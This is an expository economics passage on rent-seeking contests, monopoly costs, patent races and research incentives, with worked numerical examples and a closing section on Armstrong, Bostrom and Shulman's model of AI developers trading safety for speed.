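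Risk aversion can also change how much rivals spend. Suppose two rivals each value an even chance of $100 the same as a certain $28, and their risk aversion does not change with wealth. In the raffle, each would then spend about $19 instead of $25. Spending an extra dollar improves the odds of winning but increases the loss if the rival wins, and here the second effect is stronger. Other kinds of risk aversion may not reduce spending. Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2014) warn in *Strategically equivalent contests* that when rivals are not risk-neutral, they may spend different amounts from those in the standard solution, and a contest may have several equilibria.

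All these calculations assume that rivals choose their spending without seeing what the others have done. *Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar 2018) analyses a raffle in which rivals choose in turn, each knowing how much the earlier ones have spent. With two rivals this changes nothing, but three spend about $36, $26 and $17 on a $100 prize, or $79 in all, compared with $67 if they choose at the same time. The early movers spend more to discourage the later ones, who cut back by less than the early movers add. Five rivals in sequence spend more in total than 24 who choose simultaneously. Hinnosaar presents this as the answer to an old puzzle, which was that it seemed to take an unrealistic number of rivals to use up nearly all the prize in a raffle.

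*On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026), by contrast, finds that two rivals never use up the whole prize in a contest made up of several battles, such as a best-of-three series. This is partly because the rival that falls behind is discouraged. The upper limit on their spending depends on the smallest number of battles in which somebody can win the contest, and it approaches the full prize as that number grows. Seeing a rival's progress can therefore raise or lower spending, depending on whether the rivals spend once or keep spending as the lead changes.

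### Ratios and gaps

Tullock's formula is a convenient way to turn effort into a chance of winning, but other rules are possible. Skaperdas (1996) identified the conditions under which the formula holds. In Corchón's restatement, anyone who makes an effort must have some chance, and more effort must raise a rival's own chance and lower everyone else's. The chances must not depend on who the rivals are or on the efforts of people outside the contest. If one rival withdraws, the chances of those who remain must keep the same proportions. These conditions hold only if a rival's chance is f(xᵢ) divided by the sum of all the f(xⱼ), where f is some increasing function. If doubling everyone's effort also leaves the odds unchanged, f must be a power of effort, which gives Tullock's formula. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (2025) drops the condition about who the rivals are, so each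 rival can have its own f.

The most doubtful condition is that one contestant's withdrawal leaves the others' relative chances unchanged. Corchón gives the example of a league of three teams in which A always does better than B when they meet. Half the time C beats A and B wins the league, and the other half A beats C and wins it. A and B therefore have equal chances, but if C withdrew, A would win every time. A patent race in which each firm's luck is independent does meet the condition, because the ratio of two firms' chances equals the ratio of their hazard rates, whoever else is racing.

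In Tullock's contest only the ratio of efforts matters, so a rival that spends nothing loses to one that spends a cent. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, objected that this makes peace impossible. If neither side were spending anything, either could raise its chance from a half to certainty at almost no cost. Yet some rivals do leave each other alone, and some surrender without a fight. He proposed a rule based on the gap between efforts instead:

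p₁ = 1/(1 + e^(k(x₂ − x₁)))

Here k measures how much a given gap in effort matters. A rival that spends nothing still has some chance of winning, just as a country that surrenders may not lose everything. With k = 0.04 and a prize worth 100 to each side, both sides spending nothing is an equilibrium, because the first unit of effort would add just one unit to expected winnings. If one side instead values the prize at 400, it spends about 66, and the other spends nothing but still has a 6.7 per cent chance of winning.

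Corchón objects that under a gap rule the odds depend on whether spending is counted in dollars or cents. Adjusting k fixes this, but a gap rule still gives the same odds for outlays of $1 million and $2 million as for outlays of $101 million and $102 million, which seems wrong for many kinds of spending. The ratio form suits a race for a discovery, since a firm that does no research cannot make one. A gap rule is more plausible where a firm that stops competing can still expect a share of the market.

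### Patent races as contests

Loury's formula for a firm's expected profit has the same structure as a contest:

[h(xᵢ)/H] × [V·H/(ρ + H)] − xᵢ

The first bracket is the firm's chance of coming first. It has the form Skaperdas derived, with the hazard h in place of f. The second bracket is the discounted prize. If the hazard is proportional to x^r, this is a Tullock contest whose prize grows with total effort, because more research leads to an earlier discovery.

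If the firms hardly discount the future, the prize is nearly fixed at V and Tullock's formulas apply almost exactly. In the earlier example with h(x) = √x, r is 0.5, so the formulas give spending of 25 per cent of V for two firms and 33 per cent for three. Loury's equilibrium gave 25 and 32 per cent at a discount rate of 10 per cent. The models differ more for a lone firm. It would spend next to nothing in Tullock's contest because it has nobody to beat, but in Loury's model it spends 9 per cent of V to get the discovery sooner.

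The match is worse when the discovery is hard. Suppose each sum spent in the same example bought only a tenth as much hazard. Two racing firms would then spend only 14 per cent of V, and the average wait would be nearly 19 years. But that delay means the prize is worth only 35 per cent of V at the start, so the firms use up about 41 per cent of that value.

Baye and Hoppe generalised this correspondence. According to Chowdhury and Sheremeta, they identified conditions under which Dasgupta and Stiglitz's patent race and Fullerton and McAfee's (1999) research tournament, in which the best result wins, are each strategically equivalent to a rent-seeking contest. The tournament works like a raffle. If all attempts cost the same and are equally likely to produce the best idea, a firm that makes a third of the attempts has a one-third chance of winning.

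Baye and Hoppe call two games equivalent if every firm has the same expected profit in both for any given choices, so a theorem about spending or profits in one game also holds in the other. Chowdhury and Sheremeta require only that rivals respond to each other in the same way. Under this looser definition, equivalent contests lead to the same efforts but may leave the rivals with different profits.

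The link to Tullock's contest holds only for memoryless races like Loury's, in which no firm can build up a lead. The simple formulas also fail if firms pay as they go, as in Lee and Wilde's model, because a faster rival lowers a firm's expected research bill. In Tullock's contest, rivals' choices don't change a player's outlay once the player has chosen it.

Despite the equivalence, spending can be less wasteful in a patent race than in a contest for an existing prize. Rivals for an import licence would do best as a group to spend nothing, since somebody will get the licence anyway, but if nobody spends anything in a patent race, there is no discovery. In the √x example, about a third of what the two racers spent was worth spending even from the firms' own point of view. Corchón therefore expects a planner who cares about social welfare to stop contests for monopoly rights, but perhaps to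 subsidise contests in research.

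## The case that the contest is part of the cost of monopoly

Economists who first measured the harm from monopoly left out what firms spend to gain a monopoly. They treated the extra money buyers pay as a transfer to the monopolist, which leaves society as a whole no poorer. They counted only the loss from units that go unsold even though buyers would have paid more than the units cost to make. On a graph of price against quantity, this loss is a triangle and the monopolist's profit is a rectangle. Tullock, Krueger and Posner argued that much or all of the rectangle is also a cost to society, because firms use up resources competing for that profit.

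### The triangle and the rectangle

Suppose demand for a product is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units sold, and each unit costs 20 to make. Competing sellers would charge 20 and sell 80 units. A monopolist's profit is (80 − Q)Q, which is greatest when Q is 40, so it charges 60 and earns 1,600. Buyers would have valued the 40 unsold units at between 20 and 60 each, which is on average 20 more than they cost to make, so the deadweight-loss triangle is 800.

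Buyers lose 2,400 in all, of which 1,600 goes to the monopolist as profit and 800 goes to no one. If rivals spend the whole 1,600 on becoming the monopolist, the cost to society is 2,400. If three rivals compete in a Tullock contest with r = 1, they spend two-thirds of the profit, or about 1,067, and the cost to society is about 1,867.

Leaving out the rectangle matters most when a monopolist can raise its price only a little. At a price of 24, the triangle is 8 but the profit is 304. For small price increases, the profit grows roughly in proportion to the increase, while the triangle grows with the square of the increase. An economist who measures only triangles will therefore find small losses wherever price increases are small, no matter how much firms spend to obtain those increases.

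### Harberger's small number

In *Monopoly and Resource Allocation* (1954, reprinted 2009), Arnold Harberger estimated the triangles for American manufacturing from the profits of 73 industries between 1924 and 1928. He assumed constant unit costs, so an industry that earned more than the average return on capital was charging too much and producing too little. To estimate the missing output, he assumed that a 1 per cent rise in price reduces sales by 1 per cent (an elasticity of one).

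Harberger put the total loss at $59 million a year. It rose to $81 million, just over a tenth of one per cent of national income, when he took patents and goodwill out of the firms' capital. Part of this came from ordinary economic change. Harberger thought monopoly could account for at most a third of manufacturing profits, which gave him his figure of a thirteenth of one per cent, or about $1.40 a person in 1950s money. "I must confess that I was amazed at this result," he wrote. He set aside the transfer from buyers to monopolists, leaving it to "my more metaphysically inclined colleagues".

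Other studies of monopolies and tariffs also found small losses. Robert Mundell warned in 1962 that unless economists re-examined their tools, someone would conclude that economics had ceased to be important. Tullock quoted this warning at the start of his 1967 paper. Harvey Leibenstein proposed in 1966 that the missing harm was slack, meaning that firms sheltered from competition let their costs rise.

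In *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, Tullock (2003) recalled doubting this explanation because owners have good reason to want profits they can spend. He suggested that monopolists' profits look low because monopolies are expensive to obtain. If a firm spends $99 to drive out its rivals and then earns a monopoly profit of $100, its proper gain is only $1. He was most interested in spending to obtain government protection, which he compared to theft. Stolen goods only change hands, but thieves spend time stealing them and owners spend money on locks. Two journals rejected the paper that made this argument as wrong, and a third rejected it because its ideas were already well known.

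### Import licences in India and Turkey

Krueger, in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), made much the same argument about import quotas, apparently without having seen Tullock's. A quota makes imported goods scarce at home, so a licence to import them is worth money. In some systems, officials divided the licences among all wholesalers who applied, and too many small wholesalers went into business. In others, officials decided case by case, and firms paid for trips to the capital, moved there or hired officials' relatives.

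Krueger showed that if anyone can join this competition, the value of the output lost equals the value of the licences. Suppose a farm worker grows food worth 1 a year, 100 traders are enough to distribute the permitted imports, and the quota raises the traders' combined income to 150. People will leave farming for trade until there are 150 traders, each earning 1 on average. The extra 50 traders add nothing to the amount distributed, because the quota fixes the volume of imports. The food they would have grown is worth 50, the same as the licences.

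Krueger put the value of rents in India in 1964 at 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3 per cent of national income. Import licences made up about 70 per cent of those rents. For Turkey in 1968, she used a sample of imports that cost 547 million lira before duties and 1,443 million after, and that wholesalers sold for 3,568 million. She allowed the wholesalers a normal markup of 50 per cent, which left 1,404 million as the value of the licences, more than two and a half times what the goods had cost before duties. Imports were 6 per cent of national income, so at that ratio the licences were worth about 15 per cent of GNP.

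Krueger did not measure what people spent to get licences, and said that her figures represent a loss only "if one believes that there is competition for the rents". Marginal Revolution's *Corruption and the history of development economics* (2012) objected that writers often cite the 7.3 per cent as the amount of rent-seeking when it is an upper bound, although the post itself attributes India's figure to Turkey. Mohammad and Whalley (1984), in *Rent Seeking in India*, also treated rents as equal to costs, but included controls on capital, goods and labour markets, and estimated the loss at 30 to 45 per cent of India's GNP for 1980–81. If people had spent only half of those rents, the loss would have been 15 to 23 per cent, so the estimate depends heavily on the share of rents that people are assumed to spend.

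Krueger's model implies that giving every licence to one importer would end the competition for licences and generally raise the country's real income. It would also enrich a favoured firm, so letting people compete for licences looks fairer, even though it wastes more.

### Posner's estimates for the United States

Posner applied the argument to the American economy. He assumed that firms compete for a monopoly until the last dollar spent adds one dollar to its expected value, and that the cost of competing is constant. Under these assumptions, the firms' total spending equals the monopoly's expected value. The published version of his paper added the assumption that this spending produces nothing else of value.

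If ten firms have equal chances of winning a monopoly worth $1 million, each will spend $100,000. The winner appears to have bought its monopoly cheaply, but the other nine firms spent $900,000 trying to get it. Posner thought economists had overlooked this spending because most of it goes on failed lobbying campaigns and unsuccessful applications. The losers' spending may also partly explain why firms seem to spend so little on lobbying compared with the value of the favours they win, a puzzle that Tullock later raised.

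Harberger's figures imply an average monopoly price increase of about 6 per cent, and at that level the triangle is only 3 per cent of the rectangle. If the triangle is worth 0.1 per cent of GNP, the triangle and rectangle together would cost about 3.4 per cent. Posner rejected this calculation, even though it supported his case, because Harberger had identified monopolies by their high profits. If firms spend those profits on becoming monopolists, their recorded profits will look normal.

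Posner therefore turned to studies of prices, in which regulation had raised air fares by an average of 66 per cent. Across six regulated industries, including trucking, milk and physicians' services, he put the total cost at about 20 per cent of revenue. He then assumed that half the output of the regulated sector had similar costs, which gave a total of 1.7 per cent of GNP, compared with 0.6 per cent for monopoly in manufacturing and mining. He called the estimates crude, but one of his major conclusions was still that public regulation probably costs society more than private monopoly.

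### Cowling and Mueller's estimates

*The Social Costs of Monopoly Power* (Cowling and Mueller, 1978) found much larger costs from private monopoly. It used the accounts of 734 American firms for 1963–66 and about 100 large British firms for 1968–69. Harberger had compared each industry with the average profit rate, which already includes some monopoly profit. Cowling and Mueller instead compared each firm with an estimate of the competitive return on capital, about 12 per cent in the United States. They also excluded firms that earned less than this, so that low profits at one firm would not offset monopoly profit at another.

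They assumed that each firm had chosen its most profitable price, and inferred from its markup how much its sales would respond to a price change, rather than assuming an elasticity of one. The triangle is then half the firm's monopoly profit, as in the example with a profit of 1,600. They built up the total in steps, shown here as percentages of gross corporate product, the value that companies add.

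| What the estimate includes | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle only | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Triangle, with advertising counted as profit | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| The same, plus all advertising | 12.3 | 5.4 |
| The same, plus monopoly profit after tax | 13.1 | 7.2 |

Cowling and Mueller had no record of what other firms spent trying to win a monopoly, so they assumed that it equaled the monopolist's after-tax profit. The two are equal in Posner's example, where the winner keeps $900,000 after its own outlay and the nine losers together spent the same amount. In the American figures, this assumption adds less than one percentage point to the estimated cost of monopoly. Counting advertising as a cost adds more than eight, partly by enlarging the deadweight-loss triangle. It also places AT&T second among American firms for estimated harm, even though the company earned less than the competitive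 return.

Harberger had thought that allowing for advertising would raise his estimate by about ten cents a person. The difference between the two studies therefore depends partly on whether advertising is waste. Cowling and Mueller conceded that counting all advertising as waste overstates the cost of monopoly if some of it informs buyers. They also warned that their totals do not measure the gain from ending all monopoly at once, because they calculated each firm's figure with the rest of the economy held fixed.

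### Whether firms spend the whole profit

Firms can meet Posner's condition about the last dollar without using up the prize. In the raffle with three rivals, the last dollar each firm spends adds one dollar to its expected winnings, but its earlier dollars add more, so a third of the prize is left. Franklin Fisher argued in a 1985 response to Posner's paper that full dissipation is a special case. The contest models support this, since full dissipation in them requires free entry or a very decisive contest.

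Rogerson (1982) showed that firms with an advantage over the last entrant keep some of the rent. One such advantage is a lower fixed cost of organising to compete. Suppose three firms can each enter a raffle for the 1,600 profit at a fixed cost of 20, while any other firm must pay 150. A fourth entrant would expect to win only 100 more than it spent on tickets, which is less than its fixed cost, so it stays out. The three firms keep about 473 between them, and the contest uses up the other 70 per cent of the profit.

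Incumbents often have another advantage. When a government periodically reassigns a monopoly franchise, the current holder may do better at the next hearing than an outsider with an equally good case. If the holder has the nine-to-one advantage from the earlier raffle example, the two together spend only 288 competing for the 1,600 prize. The total cost of the monopoly is then 1,088, less than half what Posner's assumptions imply.

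Cowling and Mueller had already suggested a reply to such objections: firms may have spent resources to gain their favourable position. An incumbent's advantage makes the first franchise more valuable, so firms should fight harder for it. This reply is fair when the position was once open to all, but weaker when the advantage comes from luck or from a skill that rivals cannot buy.

The cost of competing may not be constant either. If a firm pays a former minister 300 to lobby for it, and the minister could have earned 50 elsewhere, society loses the 50 and the other 250 is a transfer. Bribes are also transfers, but Krueger and Posner both replied that people compete for well-paid official posts. Krueger described people who study for longer, or remain unemployed, in the hope of a government job. But that competition need not use up the full value of the bribes, for the same reasons that firms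 need not use up the full value of a monopoly.

### Spending that produces something of value

The assumption that spending produces nothing of value fits lobbying best. Posner's own account of the airlines departs from it. Regulation fixed fares above cost, so airlines competed for passengers by improving their service until costs rose to match the fares. Passengers valued the better service, but at less than it cost to provide, since otherwise airlines would have offered it without regulation.

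In the example with a profit of 1,600, if rivals competed by offering rebates, buyers would get that money back and only the triangle of 800 would be lost. If they competed by promising a lower price, the triangle would shrink too. If they spent the 1,600 on research, society would lose only the part that the results did not repay, and it could come out ahead. We can therefore tell little about waste from the size of the rectangle without knowing what the firms spent it on.

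Boldrin and Levine (2003), in *Rent-Seeking and Innovation*, treat developing a new product as useful but count spending to keep others from copying it as rent-seeking, whether the innovator pays for secrecy or for legal protection. In their model, the availability of patents can increase spending on secrecy, whereas Posner had argued that patents save resources by reducing inventors' need for it. The increase can occur because legal protection is worth buying only once the innovator has built up enough capacity, and the prospect of buying it can make secrecy more valuable until then.

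None of these calculations includes accidents caused by how a firm wins. Posner's version of the theft example counts the thief's time, the owner's precautions and a radio that the thief drops on the way out, but not an injury to the owner. A firm that skips a safety test to win sooner lowers the measured cost of the monopoly, because its recorded spending falls.

### The argument in antitrust today

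Posner thought that spending on the contest for monopoly profit gave courts some reason to refuse cost savings as a defence of a merger. Oliver Williamson had argued in 1968 that a merger's cost savings could outweigh the triangle it creates. Suppose a merger makes the competitive industry in the example a monopoly but lowers unit cost from 20 to 5. The price rises to 52.50 and output falls to 47.5 units. The savings are worth about 712 and the triangle about 528, so society gains about 184. But the monopoly's profit is about 2,256, and if firms spend more than about 8 per cent of that competing for it or getting the merger approved, society is worse off.

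Williamson's method remains common. Carlton, in *Errors in Antitrust Enforcement Matter More than You Think*, describes it as comparing the world after a merger with an initial world without market power. This comparison leaves out what firms spend to get from one to the other. *The Horizontal Merger Efficiency Fallacy* (2024) also opposes the current efficiencies defence and recommends that the American merger guidelines drop it.

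The two leading camps in American antitrust also leave spending to win a monopoly out of the main harms they emphasise. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Antitrust Enforcement in the Crosshairs* reports that post-Chicago economists worry mainly about higher prices and less innovation, while the New Brandeisians, who want stricter enforcement, emphasise inequality, slower growth and damage to democracy. Posner's concern about regulation has kept more followers. In comments to the American antitrust agencies in 2025, the International Center for Law & Economics complained that many of today's anti-monopolists largely ignore monopolies that governments grant.

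## The case that competition can leave research too slow

Rivals in a race weigh what they spend against what they might win. A discovery also benefits people outside the race, such as buyers who would have paid more than the price and researchers who build on the result. A firm has no reason to count these gains when deciding how much research to do, so it may do too little even when a rival pushes it to do more.

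### Arrow's argument

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated research as the production of information and argued that a free market would produce too little of it. One reason is that research is risky and firms cannot insure against its failure, because an insured inventor would have less reason to succeed. A large company can spread the risk over many small projects, but Arrow thought this only a partial solution.

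Information is also hard to own. A buyer cannot judge its value until the seller reveals it, and by then the buyer has it for free. Anyone who does pay can reproduce it cheaply and compete with the seller. Patents help, but they cannot cover everything an invention leads to. If tests show that a certain metal resists heat, another inventor might try chemically related metals, using the first inventor's discovery without paying for it. Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose results serve only as a starting point for other research.

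The last reason is that letting another person use an idea costs society almost nothing. Ideally everyone could use it for free, but then the inventor would not recover the cost of the research. Any price that rewards the inventor keeps some people from using the invention.

Arrow showed that inventors can earn less than their inventions are worth to society, even if they own them completely. With the earlier demand curve, P = 100 − Q, competing producers who make each unit for 20 sell 80 units. An inventor who cuts the unit cost to 10 can charge them a royalty of 10 a unit and earn 800. If everyone could use the invention free of charge, the price would fall to 10 and society would gain 850, so the inventor collects nearly all of the gain. A monopolist would gain only 425 from the same invention, because it sells fewer units.

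The inventor's share of the benefit is smaller for a bigger invention. If the unit cost falls from 80 to 20, the most profitable royalty is 40, which sets the price at 60 and earns the inventor 1,600. Free use of the invention would be worth 3,000 to society. If the research costs 2,000, no firm will do it, although society would gain 1,000. Arrow inferred a bias against major inventions, and concluded that governments or other bodies that do not depend on profit would have to finance some research.

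### Social and private returns

Economists usually measure this gap by comparing two rates of return on research. The private return is what the innovating firm earns. The social return, as a policy note from the Clinton White House defines it, also includes imitators' profits and the benefits to buyers. In *Social and Private Rates of Return from Industrial Innovations*, Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1977) estimated both for 17 innovations and found a median social return of 56 per cent and a median private return of 25 per cent. A similar study led by Tewksbury found a median social return of 99 per cent.

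Seventeen innovations are a small sample. Economy-wide calculations avoid having to choose cases by comparing all research spending, including failures, with all the growth it may have caused. Suppose a country spends 2.7 per cent of its income on research each year and grows by 1.8 per cent a year as a result. Each year's spending then adds two-thirds of its cost to income in every later year, a return of 67 per cent. Bryan and Williams report that American figures give a return of up to 67 per cent. This return already includes the losses from duplicated work and business stealing, since both reduce the growth a country gets for its money.

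Research does not cause all growth. Some comes from new machinery, practice on the job or improvements that no research budget records. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Jones and Summers (2020) adjusted for several such sources and still found benefits many times the cost. Bryan and Williams report an adjusted return of at least 20 per cent, both on average and for additional spending. They also cite a 2013 study by Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, which used firms' closeness in technology and in product markets to estimate social returns at least twice as high as private ones.

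Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, put the opposing forces into a single model of economic growth. In their model, innovators collect only part of the value of a new product and later researchers learn from earlier ones, both of which lead to too little research. But firms also duplicate each other's work and take profits from existing products, which lead to too much. To represent duplication, they assumed that discoveries rise with total research spending raised to a power between zero and one. If the power is a half, doubling total spending produces only 41 per cent more discoveries, although each firm expects to double its own discoveries by doubling its own spending.

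When they fitted the model to economic data, they almost always found too little research, mainly because innovators collect so little of the value they create. The exceptions required both extreme duplication and a very high interest rate. In 1998, they had estimated that the best level of research spending was at least four times the actual level.

This is good evidence that economies as a whole do too little research, but a particular race can still be too fast. If an innovation's yearly benefits are constant and last forever, Mansfield's medians imply that it is worth about 2.2 times as much to society as to the innovator. Loury's two firms in the √x example would be too slow only if that ratio were above 4.5. The case that research is too slow is stronger when losers share in the reward or when one firm falls behind.

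### When the loser also gains

Loury assumed that losers get nothing. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, dropped this assumption in a race between two identical firms that pay for research as they do it. In his numerical examples, a firm's hazard rate equals its effort, its yearly cost is half the square of its effort, and the discount rate is 5 per cent. The winner receives 0.23, and the loser receives either nothing or, if it can copy the discovery immediately and for free, the same amount.

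| | Each firm's effort when racing | Best effort for the two together | Average wait when racing (years) | Average wait at best effort (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 0.1667 | 0.0853 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| Free, immediate imitation | 0.0726 | 0.1290 | 6.9 | 3.9 |

When the winner takes all, each firm works about twice as hard as is best for the pair, but with free imitation each works only a little more than half as hard as it should. Firms still do some research under free imitation because a firm that succeeds gets its own payoff of 0.23 sooner.

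The difference depends on whether a rival's success hurts or helps the loser. While the race continues, each firm's position is worth its expected winnings minus the cost of its remaining research. When a rival succeeds, the firm gives up that position and receives the loser's reward. In the winner-take-all example, it gives up 0.064 and gets nothing, whereas with free imitation it gives up 0.158 and gets 0.23.

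Each firm ignores how its effort affects the other. If losing leaves a firm worse off than continuing to race, that effect is harmful and both firms work too hard. If losing leaves a firm better off, the effect is beneficial and both work too little. With Doraszelski's numbers, the two effects balance when the loser receives about 52 per cent of what the winner receives.

The same comparison determines how a firm reacts when its rival speeds up. If losing would hurt the firm, it speeds up too, in what Doraszelski calls a preemption game. If the firm would gain from the rival's success, it slows down and lets the rival pay for the research, in what he calls a waiting game. Most real races probably fall between his two examples, because copying takes time and money. In AI, too, much depends on how fast rivals can catch up.

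Doraszelski's comparisons count only the firms' own rewards. If buyers and other researchers also benefit, the best level of effort is higher in both rows of the table. But he also mentions evidence that some firms surround an invention with extra patents to keep others from improving on it or inventing substitutes, and society may then gain less than the firms do.

### How a race can fizzle out

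Competition can also fade because one firm gets ahead. In one model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a firm's hazard rate rises the longer it works on a problem, and no firm can speed up its research. A firm working alone would expect a profit, but two firms that both stayed in the race until the discovery would expect losses.

Suppose firm A starts a month before firm B. A always has more experience, so B can never become the favourite, and A is the first to reach the point where staying to the end is profitable even if B stays in too. After that A will never quit, which forces B to quit. B can foresee this, so it drops out at the start, even though it might have had nearly an even chance of making the discovery first.

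Another model in the same paper lets firms choose their speed. Suppose the prize is $100 million, and in each period a firm can take one step towards it for $10 million or two steps for $24 million. Firms learn of each other's moves only afterwards. If both are four steps from the finish, each takes two steps at a time. They tie after two periods, having spent $96 million between them, and chance decides the winner. If one firm has four steps left and the other has six, the follower quits. The leader then takes one step at a time, finishing in four periods for $40 million.

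Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, explained why one firm can go at its own pace in the turn-by-turn races described earlier. Working back from the finish, each firm can calculate the greatest distance from which the other would still find winning worthwhile. If one firm is inside its own limit and its rival is outside, the rival gives up because it knows the first firm would outdo any reasonable effort. Vickers worked out an example in which progress rises with the square root of spending, the firms have the same discount rate and turns are very short. A firm that values the prize four times as much as its rival can then start almost twice as far from the finish as its rival and still make it give up.

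When luck affects progress, the follower usually keeps trying. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader works harder than the follower. Vickers calculated how much both firms slow down as the gap widens in a race to complete a set number of stages for a prize of 1. When each firm has one stage left, each chooses a hazard (its rate of completing a stage) of 0.667 per period. If the leader has one stage left and the follower has two, the leader's hazard falls to 0.378 and the follower's is 0.250. If the follower has three left, they choose 0.170 and 0.069. The average wait until either firm completes a stage rises from 0.75 periods to 1.6 and then to 4.2. Vickers left out discounting, which probably exaggerates the slowdown because a firm without a serious rival had no reason to hurry.

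When a follower quits, the firms no longer pay for duplicated work, which may be good for them as a group. But the remaining firm sets its pace by its own reward alone, so the threshold of 4.5 no longer applies, and any benefit the firm doesn't collect is enough to make research too slow. In the √x example, a lone firm takes 3.3 years on average to make the discovery. If the discovery is worth 2.2 times as much to society as to the firm, the best average wait for society with a single laboratory is 2.4 years.

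### When overtaking keeps the race alive

Followers keep competing when they have a realistic chance of taking the lead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* models a two-stage race in which firms must make a preliminary invention before they can work on a patentable design. A firm with less experience may make the preliminary invention first. It then becomes the favourite, and the former leader may quit. The follower therefore often has reason to stay in the first stage, at least for a time, but it drops out at the start if its prospects are poor enough.

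Delays in learning what rivals are doing also make overtaking possible. In the example with steps, a follower only one step behind can catch up before the leader reacts. If the leader has one step left and the follower two, the follower gives up 72 per cent of the time and otherwise takes two steps, hoping the leader takes only one. Halving the delay halves the lead needed to end the race. Firms that can watch each other closely may therefore compete less, because the leader can respond to any attempt to catch up.

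Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, also studied a two-stage race and found that both firms increase their research if the follower catches up. A larger prize also helps keep a race going, because it gives firms a reason to compete when they are further from the finish. In the race with steps, though, the extra work is duplication.

### Slow research can still be careless

Even if firms do too little research, they may release the results too soon. *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2015) models firms that make a breakthrough in secret and then choose when to patent it. The innovation becomes more valuable as the firm develops it, but the fear that a rival will patent first can make the firm patent too early. Other forces in the model make firms wait too long. For example, a firm that keeps developing its innovation ignores the research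 costs its rivals pay in the meantime.

Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted a version of the model to American seed breeding in the late 1980s and found that the fear of coming second was stronger there. The best research time was 43 per cent longer than the time firms took, and the innovations they patented gave society 62 per cent of the value it could have had. These losses came from unfinished development rather than accidents, but a firm deciding how long to test a product for safety faces the same pressure, and outsiders may bear much of the harm.

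A larger reward for the winner can speed up research that is too slow, but it also means that a team loses more if a rival finishes first while the team is running another test. Public funding of the kind Arrow favoured can pay for more research without increasing the reward for finishing first.

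## The case that AI rivals give up safety to win

A team that stops to run another safety test may lose the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents one of the first models of an AI race, built around this problem. The teams in the model have fixed resources and choose only how much safety to give up for a better chance of finishing first.

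### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a random capability, c, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum μ. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

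A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If the AI works, the prize for winning, V, is therefore 1 − (1 − e) = e.

A team that gives up all its safety raises its score by only 1, so μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 10, a careless team can rarely overtake a more capable one. If μ is close to 0, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

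As in an all-pay auction, the highest score is certain to win the single prize. But unlike a losing bidder, a losing team is no worse off for having cut safety, because its AI never runs. The race wastes value by lowering the chance that the winner's AI will work.

### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues first assumed that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Under this assumption, all n teams choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n.

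If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. The same comparison gives

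s = x/(en − e + 1)

again with a ceiling of 1. More capable teams are safer, because they would probably win anyway and so have more to lose from a dangerous AI. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety of 0.25, and one with a capability of 1.5 chooses 0.75.

When everyone's capability is public, the result depends on d, the best team's lead over the runner-up. The best team wins with a safety of d/e, capped at 1, which is the highest safety at which the runner-up has no reason to overtake it. For example, if e is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4. The runner-up could overtake only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, which would make winning worth less than 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the runner-up does better by not overtaking. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the runner-up could win with a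 safety of just under 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by losing.

If the two best teams are exactly level, the winner's safety is zero and disaster is certain. Evenly matched rivals therefore use up the whole value of the prize, as they do on average in the all-pay auction, but here they spend no money.

The table shows the chance of disaster, in per cent, that these solutions imply when enmity is 1.

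| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| Five teams, μ = 2 | 60 | 67 | 67 |
| Two teams, μ = 10 | 0 | 1.3 | 9.7 |
| Five teams, μ = 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 22 |

A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety, since it was unlikely to win anyway. Slightly stronger teams then have to cut theirs to stay ahead, which puts pressure on the teams above them in turn. This is why the risk is higher when teams know their own capabilities than when they know nothing.

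If teams know each other's capabilities, the winner is dangerous whenever the runner-up is close behind, however capable both are. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which requires every other team to be weaker still. As μ grows, the chance that all n teams are weak shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ, but the chance that the best two are close shrinks only in proportion to 1/μ.

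Public information can be safer than private. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent if both know everything. But lower enmity never raises the risk, so Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, and warned that secrecy could hinder trust. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* explores another way to make winning matter less, in which developers commit to donating much of any extremely large profit.

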